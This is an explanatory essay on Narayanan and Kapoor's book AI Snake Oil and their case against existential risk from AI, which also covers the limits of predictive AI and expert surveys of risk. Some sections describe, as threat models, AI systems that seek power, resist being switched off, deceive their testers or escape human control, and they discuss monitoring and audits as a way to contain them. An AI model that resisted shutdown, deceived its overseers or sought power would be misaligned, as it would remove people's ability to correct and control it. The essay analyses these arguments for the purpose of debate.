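# AI Snake Oil's Case Against Existential Risk from Artificial General Intelligence

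## The book, the essay that followed and the argument they oppose

*AI Snake Oil* is a 2024 book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, about what artificial intelligence (AI) can and cannot do. Much of it concerns products that do not work as their sellers claim. The fifth chapter is about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is unlikely. They have since expanded the chapter into a general account of how AI will affect society, called "AI as normal technology". They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so, as people and institutions worked out how to use them.

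Their opponents, many of whom work in AI safety, expect AI systems to become far more capable than people, perhaps within years. They fear that nobody will know how to keep such systems from acting against human interests.

### The authors and their texts

When the book came out, Narayanan directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was completing a doctorate in computer science, according to the university's engineering school. According to his newsletter biography, Narayanan had earlier led a project on how companies collect personal data online and had done some of the first work showing that machine learning reproduces cultural stereotypes.

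Princeton University Press published the book on 24 September 2024. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing the pair's work for the online journal Jotwell in June 2026, called the book "two books in one": an exposé of software that courts, employers and universities buy to predict how people will behave, and a fairly optimistic account of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Ohm also noted that chapter 5 presents the arguments about catastrophe only in "inchoate form". The essays contain the developed version.

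Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published the main essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. Its four parts cover the speed of progress, what a world with advanced AI might look like, risks, and policy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they were stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they did not answer the literature on superintelligence point by point. Critics have therefore had to reconstruct which claims the argument depends on, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not always recognised these reconstructions as their own view.

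A shorter follow-up, "AGI is not a milestone", came out in May 2025. On 9 September 2025 the authors published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misreadings of the essay, and they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. They also wrote a new preface and epilogue for the paperback of the book, which the distributor Ingram Academic (2025) lists with a publication date of 23 September 2025. They are writing a second book and said in the guide that they planned to finish it in late 2026 for publication in 2027. They explain on their newsletter's page about the first book that *AI Snake Oil* deals with the present and near-term effects of AI, and the new project with its future effects. Chapter 5 is therefore the part of the first book closest to the second book's subject.

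### What the main terms mean

In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically relevant tasks as well as any human. In the essay, they mention a stricter definition, a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks, and explain why it is a poor threshold. Once machines do a task cheaply, its market value falls and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. The list of economically valuable tasks therefore changes, and the threshold moves further away. In the May follow-up, they argued that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold at all, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They also doubt that anyone would necessarily know, even afterwards, that AGI had arrived.

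Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", mainly because they think animals, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. The authors distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which someone with bad intentions directs the system, and from accidents, in which the system malfunctions. A misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but causes harm because the design or command differs from what its designers or user actually wanted.

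An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Because permanent loss of control is enough, the argument for existential risk can hold even if nobody dies.

### The argument for existential risk

The argument owes its modern form largely to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" and 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system may be extremely good at reaching goals that are trivial or harmful. He also argued that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals: staying switched on, keeping its goals from being changed and gathering resources. The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without ill will, it would have reason to harm people, because they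 might switch it off and they need resources that it could turn into paperclips.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this argument into six premises that a reader can accept or reject separately. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and set 2070 as the deadline for every premise.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by holding power over people.
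2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and on a large scale. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total as the mark.
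5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith attaches a probability to each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the chance of catastrophe is the product of the six:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises lowers the total quickly. Someone who gave every premise 60 per cent would end up below 5 per cent. An objection that halves the probability of any one premise, with the others unchanged, also halves the total. Carlsmith's own "highly-unstable" estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and had risen above 10 per cent by May 2022.

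In Carlsmith's account, this danger differs from an ordinary technological disaster because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, and might outmatch them. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in capability, on AI that improves itself, or on one system coming to dominate the world. The argument also does not rest on the word "intelligence", which Carlsmith uses only as a label for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. Carlsmith is cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species, because people will control much of how they build AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

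### How chapter 5 proceeds

Narayanan and Kapoor organise their chapter (pages 150 to 178) under headings that follow the questions a sceptical general reader might ask. They do not go through Carlsmith's premises in order.

The chapter begins with "What Do the Experts Think?" because surveys and open letters are how most people encounter the subject. The next two sections, "The Ladder of Generality" and "What's Next on the Ladder?", are about how near AGI is. The first describes the history of computing as a series of rungs, each needing less work than the last to perform a new task. "Accelerating Progress?" considers whether AI that helps to build better AI could climb the remaining rungs very quickly. The possibility at the centre of Bostrom's and Carlsmith's work, a powerful system acting against its makers, isn't covered until "Rogue AI?", a section of about four pages that starts on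 page 168.

The last part, on policy, has sections titled "A Global Ban on Powerful AI?" and "A Better Approach: Defending against Specific Threats". They contrast stopping people from building powerful AI with protecting the particular things an attacker would target, with or without AI. The authors' example is an engineered pandemic. Laboratories can already create dangerous viruses, so better laboratory security and controls on the components would help in either case.

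In *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (Understanding AI, 2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee called the chapter a favourite case for scepticism about existential risk. He took from it the view that future AI will have neither the capacity nor the motivation to gain power in the physical world. The chapter and the essay support the claim about capacity much more than the claim about motivation.

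### Which premises the authors dispute

A diagram in the essay shows Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy more clearly than the chapter does. It traces a causal chain from rising capability, through AI systems gaining power, to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the starting point, since they expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They write that people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power, and so put their hopes in making powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on keeping power from capable systems. Their arguments correspond to Carlsmith's premises as follows.

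| Carlsmith's premise | Narayanan and Kapoor's answer |
|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become possible | Probably, but gradually. Nobody knows how many rungs of the ladder remain, and self-improvement is unlikely to bring a sudden jump. |
| Strong incentives exist to deploy them | Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulators can punish companies that cut corners. |
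| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | A system that takes orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. Deception is an engineering problem. |
| Some systems seek power at great cost | This is a "speculative" risk: further research may show that the true risk is zero. |
| Power-seeking grows until humanity is disempowered | Audits, monitoring and restricted access keep power out of AI's reach, and AI acting alone will not be more capable than people using AI. |
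| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | No objection. |

Some of the answers weaken Carlsmith's argument more than others. Slower progress alone would only delay the steps he describes, since none of them needs a sudden leap. It helps the authors' case indirectly, because gradual improvement gives people time to notice failures and correct them.

The argument about early failures in minor jobs works well against the paperclip machine, which lacks the judgment to hide what it is doing. Carlsmith's third premise describes a harder case, a system that behaves well enough in minor jobs to be given major ones and seeks power only in circumstances that its testers never produced. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can examine a system's internals, that better AI also improves the detection of deception, and that there are further safeguards outside the system. The largest open question in their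 case is probably whether these replies are good enough, because if they fail, the case depends on disputing the fifth premise and on people's ability to contain a system whose goals they have misjudged.

### What the authors grant

They concede more than the title *AI Snake Oil* suggests. In chapter 5 they call AGI a "serious long-term possibility", though they add that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". In the essay they allow that AI methods may improve suddenly, that these methods could perhaps improve themselves, and that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard bioweapons as a real danger to which AI could contribute. They also leave out military AI, a substantial omission in an argument about whether machines could take power from people. They say military AI involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

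The essay's predictions also cover a limited period. They describe what the authors consider the median outcome in a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but has not gone beyond that stage. Of what comes afterwards, they write, "We do not know." They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial economy but not about computers. So when they call an AI catastrophe unlikely, they mean within this period, for which they give no end date. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

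### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed reply to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander, a doctor who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote for the AI Futures Project. This nonprofit research group is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In April 2025, two weeks before the essay appeared, the group released "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In it, AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years and the United States and China fall into an arms race, according to Ethan Zuckerman's summary in Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). In one of its two endings people lose control of AI; in the other, governments slow development down in time. Vice President JD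 Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and in July 2026 the group followed it with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor disputes six theses: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that policymakers can give "speculative" risks a low priority, and that it is too early to prepare for distant ones. All six objections rest on the group's expectation that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will then outgrow any limit inferred from today's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the guide that Alexander "mostly talks past us", and declined to answer point by point.

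## Why the book separates predictive AI from generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *AI Snake Oil* that AI does not work is mostly about predictive AI, so it is not their whole answer to people like Alexander. Their opening chapter imagines a world with a single word, "vehicle", for everything from bicycles to spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, so they separate predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive AI forecasts what a person will do, or what will happen to them, so that someone can make a decision about that person. Generative AI produces text, images, code and other content. They write that predictive AI will "likely never work", because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. They describe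 generative AI as remarkably capable and improving quickly.

### From past records to a decision about a person

Developers of a predictive system start with records of people whose outcomes they know. They choose one outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, and use machine learning to find a formula that links it to other facts in the records. The formula turns the same kinds of facts about a new person into a score, which a bank, employer or court uses to decide how to treat that person.

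COMPAS, one of the most common tools for assessing defendants in the United States, works in this way. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that after their arrest, defendants answer 137 questions, including whether their parents have ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces a score from 1 to 10 and labels it low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). A judge can consider the score when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial.

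Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but no record shows every crime, so the developers of COMPAS predict re-arrest instead. Such substitutions are common. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. It found 47 and studied eight in detail, including these five.

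| System | What the user wants to know | What the system predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release the defendant, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate the family |
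| HireVue | How well an applicant would do the job | Success after joining the firm | Whether to interview or hire the applicant |
| Upstart | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro | How much medical care a patient needs | The cost of the patient's care | Whether to put the patient in a programme for high-risk patients |

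The substitution of cost for need matters most for ImpactPro. Some people have poor access to healthcare, so their care costs little even when they are very ill, and a system that predicts costs will underestimate their needs.

### Why the authors expect such systems to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of three defendants who have the same age, the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal histories. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to offend again. A tool that uses only the recorded facts gives all three the same score. Chance also makes prediction harder, since some people commit crimes on the spur of the moment.

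People also change their behaviour in response to a scoring system. American officials once considered giving donated kidneys first to the patients a model predicted would live longest after a transplant. This would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, weakening the incentive to look after failing kidneys. Patients and doctors helped design the system, someone noticed the problem, and the planners dropped the idea.

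A third difficulty is that the records often describe different people from those the system will judge. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pre-trial decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those records, so courts there detain too many people. Records also reflect what people have already done about a problem. One hospital model rated asthma patients as unlikely to be readmitted because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they recovered well.

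Even an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is leaving because they are moving to another city.

Better AI could solve some of these problems more fully than others. Developers can collect records from the right population, and they can sometimes run experiments to learn which decisions help. But better software cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded or foresee an event that depends on chance. Only this last kind of limit would also apply to a much more capable AI, so the evidence for it matters most to the argument about catastrophe.

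### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known evidence comes from a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). Narayanan co-authored the paper and later taught a course on the limits of prediction with the sociologist Matthew Salganik. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, collecting 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

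Interviewers had just collected the data for age 15, and no outside researcher had seen them. So the organisers gave contestants the age-15 results for half the families and asked them to predict six outcomes for the others: the child's grades and "grit", whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams entered valid predictions.

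The organisers scored them with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Forecasts were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the technique, so nearly every team did badly on the same families.

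The scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with one another, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach...*, partly because 21 per cent of caregivers in the training data had lost a job but only 6 per cent of families had been evicted. Even so, the forecasts of school grades were poor.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, later tested whether the contest's six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The complex models improved on a formula with a single variable by a median of only 0.01.

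Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was about 0.6 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income, both of which tend to persist. Cantrell and colleagues worked with only 2,121 families and left out newer methods, including language models. They were also predicting six years ahead, while social services often need forecasts for the next few weeks or months.

### Chance and missing information

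Statisticians call the part of a forecast's error that no skill can remove *irreducible error*. In everyday terms, it is the part that comes from chance. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use a broader definition that also covers missing information. Suppose a group of children look identical in every recorded respect. The best possible forecast for each of them is the group's average outcome, and each child will still differ from that average. Any forecaster who gets the average wrong adds a second error, which they call learning error:

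expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + squared error in estimating their average

Data on more families would help researchers estimate each group's average but wouldn't change the variation within groups. Asking each family more questions would reduce that variation, but it would also make the averages harder to learn. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

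To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. The father of a girl they call Bella died after the last interview the model used, her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades fell. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, but he got 1.75 because for one term he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. Other causes were already present at age 9. Lola, for example, did better than expected with help from a neighbour and relatives the survey had not asked about.

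A more capable system with access to more information might do better than the contestants did. An investigator who asked the right questions could have found out about the help that Lola received, although a later death in the family may be impossible to foresee when a child is nine. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) makes the general point that an error is irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has, so nobody can know how close today's forecasts are to the true limit.

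*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), which has Kapoor among its many co-authors, tries to estimate the part that is due to chance. It reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. Some contestants used a survey with about 1,400 usable cases, and others used government records on about 6 million people. The organisers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people who had a child that the model identified with the share of people it picked who did have one. The best model scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the government records.

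Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which the only things that mattered were age, partnership, the wish for a child, and chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. A forecaster who knew everything except the outcomes of those chance events would have scored 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 on the government records. The chance they could measure therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Chance in people's jobs, health and relationships must explain some of the rest, but nobody knows how much.

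### Criminal risk scores, Epic's sepsis tool and other products

Products on the market have had a similar record. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Overall, they were right 62 per cent of the time, while the commercial product COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two facts about the defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

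Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that criminal risk tools are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. But courts also have to ask whether the tools are better than judges, and even a weak forecast can be better than a judge's. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others that replacing judges with a machine-learning model in bail decisions could cut detentions by 40 per cent without increasing crime. If that is right, "snake oil" is too harsh a name for some of these systems, although neither software nor people predict crime well.

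In 2017, Epic, a large American healthcare technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic measured the tool's accuracy as the probability that it would give a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported a figure between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool. In 2021, outside researchers measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

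The sepsis tool is a poor example of the limits to prediction, though Wang and colleagues present it as one. They describe biological systems as relatively deterministic compared with social ones. The episode shows that a seller's accuracy figure may not hold up in practice and that hospitals may buy a product before anyone outside the company has checked it, but it doesn't show that sepsis can't be predicted well.

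More broadly, they found that all seven flaws they examined, including unrepresentative data and a poor choice of outcome, affect all eight systems they studied. The evidence for some systems is partial, often because the companies disclose so little. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter post on the paper, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, that the researchers supplied their own arguments where necessary. The researchers also chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, so applying the finding to every such system is an extrapolation. The finding is enough to support their practical proposal that developers should have to show that a system of this kind is justified before anyone uses it.

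### The verdict on generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and write that most of it is predictive. They do not apply this description to chatbots in general. They use chatbots in their own research and encourage their students to use AI. In 2024 they complained that generative AI was "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse" as a product, and compared the situation to everyone in the world receiving a free buzzsaw. They mention AI-written mushroom foraging guides sold on Amazon, in which a mistake could kill a reader.

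They expected better technology and new laws to solve most of these problems in the long run. Generative AI has become far more capable since then.

The book's discussion of facial recognition explains the split better than its definitions do. Software that compares two clear photographs makes very few mistakes, because the pictures contain everything it needs to identify the face. Software that guesses a person's emotions from a photograph makes many more, because a face does not reliably show what someone feels. On this view, AI can become very good at tasks where the data contain the answer, such as recognising faces or writing computer code, but will stay poor at tasks where they do not, such as guessing emotions or predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime.

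*AI Snake Oil* also points out that facial recognition is dangerous mainly because it works so well, for example when a government uses it to identify protesters. The book therefore holds that AI can cause harm when it works as well as when it fails.

### What the split contributes to the case against catastrophe

Because of this distinction, Narayanan and Kapoor can doubt that AI will take over the world without claiming that it is fake. They can accept each advance in chatbots and agents and still stand by what they have said about bail scores. Their critics sometimes treat the failures of predictive tools as the basis for the whole case. Alexander, for instance, objects that such tools are a poor guide to how fast language models will spread.

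The evidence on prediction also leads the authors to a more general idea, that some outcomes are hard for anyone to foresee, however intelligent they are. If taking power required an AI system to forecast the behaviour of millions of people years ahead, greater intelligence might help it less than Bostrom's argument suggests.

How much this protects people depends on what such a system would need to predict. Contestants in the Fragile Families Challenge had to make one forecast, six years in advance, from answers other people had collected. A system acting in the world could ask its own questions, watch what happened and change its plan. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts to be better over very short periods, such as a day. A well-chosen question can also help a lot. In the Dutch contest, a model that knew only whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64 on the survey,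 not far behind the best model. A system could also make some outcomes more predictable by influencing them, as a judge does by keeping a defendant in jail.

The evidence also does not show that general-purpose systems will remain weak. Most of the tasks that matter to Carlsmith's argument, such as scientific research and engineering, do not depend on forecasting individual lives. A system could predict reoffending no better than a stranger and still be excellent at hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor need other arguments against that possibility. The difficulty of social prediction also applies to their own forecast that AI will change society gradually.

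### Language models that forecast and decide about people

When the book came out, the two kinds of AI were mostly used in different products. Researchers have since adapted language models to predict what will happen to people, with mixed results. In the 2024 Dutch contest, one team fine-tuned a language model on life histories written as text. The model scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method that combines many decision trees.

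Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LifeSentence*. They fine-tuned a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey and used it to predict what would happen next, given each person's history up to a random point. It predicted the right type of event, such as a marriage or a change of job, 61.6 per cent of the time, against 58.2 per cent for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, against 15.0 per cent.

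The large improvement in timing suggests that older methods missed patterns in the records, so some of the error that looked irreducible may have been learning error. The task was also easier than many that courts and employers face. Some events almost always follow others, as the end of military service follows its start, and the model did not have to predict whether anything would happen. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model could predict which of two similar defendants would reoffend.

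These results blur the line between predictive and generative systems, but the tasks remain distinct. "Generative" describes what a model produces, and "predictive" describes how someone uses it, so a language model that scores job applicants is both. Such a model still couldn't distinguish between the three defendants with identical records. It might do better if it could read interviews or letters that a questionnaire leaves out, but the improvement would come partly from the new information. AI's strong recent results in forecasting contests mostly concern public events, which a model can read a great deal about, so they are weaker evidence that AI can predict a private individual's future.

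Language models also create a problem that the definition in *Against Predictive Optimization* does not cover. The paper covers systems that predict a specific outcome, such as re-arrest, which researchers can later check. But an employer can ask a chatbot which applicant is best without naming an outcome. Wang and colleagues would probably class this as automating human judgment rather than prediction, and outsiders would find it harder to measure how often the chatbot is wrong. An AI agent may combine prediction, judgment and text generation in one job, for example by reading applications, estimating who will stay in the post and writing to the people it has chosen. The evidence from Fragile Families is good reason to distrust its estimate of who will stay, but has little bearing on how well it reads or writes.

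## Expert surveys and estimates of the probability of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor are as sceptical of forecasts of human extinction as of forecasts of a child's school grades. In chapter 5, they do not treat AI researchers as special authorities on the subject. People who build AI know how it works, but whether it causes a catastrophe also depends on what governments, companies and users do, and computer scientists have no particular expertise in that.

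### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports medians of about 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2023 the group asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large figures. The question set no deadline, so respondents may have been thinking of periods ranging from the next decade to the next thousand years.

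The response rate in 2023 was 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that if people who worry about AI are more likely to answer such surveys, the results will exaggerate how worried researchers are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they worked hard to reduce this bias and that most surveys of AI researchers have weaker methods. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI could cause it.

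Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. The London survey's response rate was 4 per cent, which also makes it more exposed than the AI Impacts survey to bias from who chose to answer.

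In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

The closest recent comparison for probabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts and experienced forecasters in May and June 2026. It covers a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a lower threshold than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

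Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The same experts estimated a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a much deadlier catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1 per cent.

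### Past cases, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their main objection in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to similar past cases, a precise model or personal judgement, but that only personal judgement is available for AI.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, but it would still be accurate enough for setting prices. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have tried to use the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

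A model can help estimate a risk when there are few or no past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how frequency falls as size increases and extend the pattern to larger impacts. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how powerful an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture.

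The nearest equivalents for AI start from a guess about how much computation the human brain performs and use it to estimate how much AGI would need. They do not address loss of control. Carlsmith's calculation does, and it resembles a model because it multiplies six probabilities, but each probability is a judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, similarly told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

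### How widely the estimates vary

Scribner also lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99 per cent; Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent; and Elon Musk at about 20 per cent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun declines to give a number but thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) adds Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

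People who are often quoted may have unusual views, so organised forecasting exercises are better evidence. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly.

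| Who gave the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Concerned experts, follow-up | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, follow-up | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

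The concerned and sceptical groups differ by a factor of more than 160, even though they were forecasting the same event.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in the safety community a high estimate can signal commitment. Self-selection can have large effects. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters as a group lean towards worry, because forecasting overlaps socially with movements concerned about existential risk. The superforecasters' low median is some evidence against that. The essay leaves out reasons why estimates might be too low, because Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof is on people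 who want to restrict AI.

### Whether a track record can settle the matter

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against simply trusting the forecasters with the best records, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and mistakes about rare events barely affect ordinary forecasting scores.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is better, but only on the small share of questions where the true figure is under 1 per cent, and only slightly better on those. If G's minimum is ε, F's average advantage per question is around ε² on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. Luck moves the scores far more than that, so the number of forecasts needed to tell F and G apart is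 roughly:

1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

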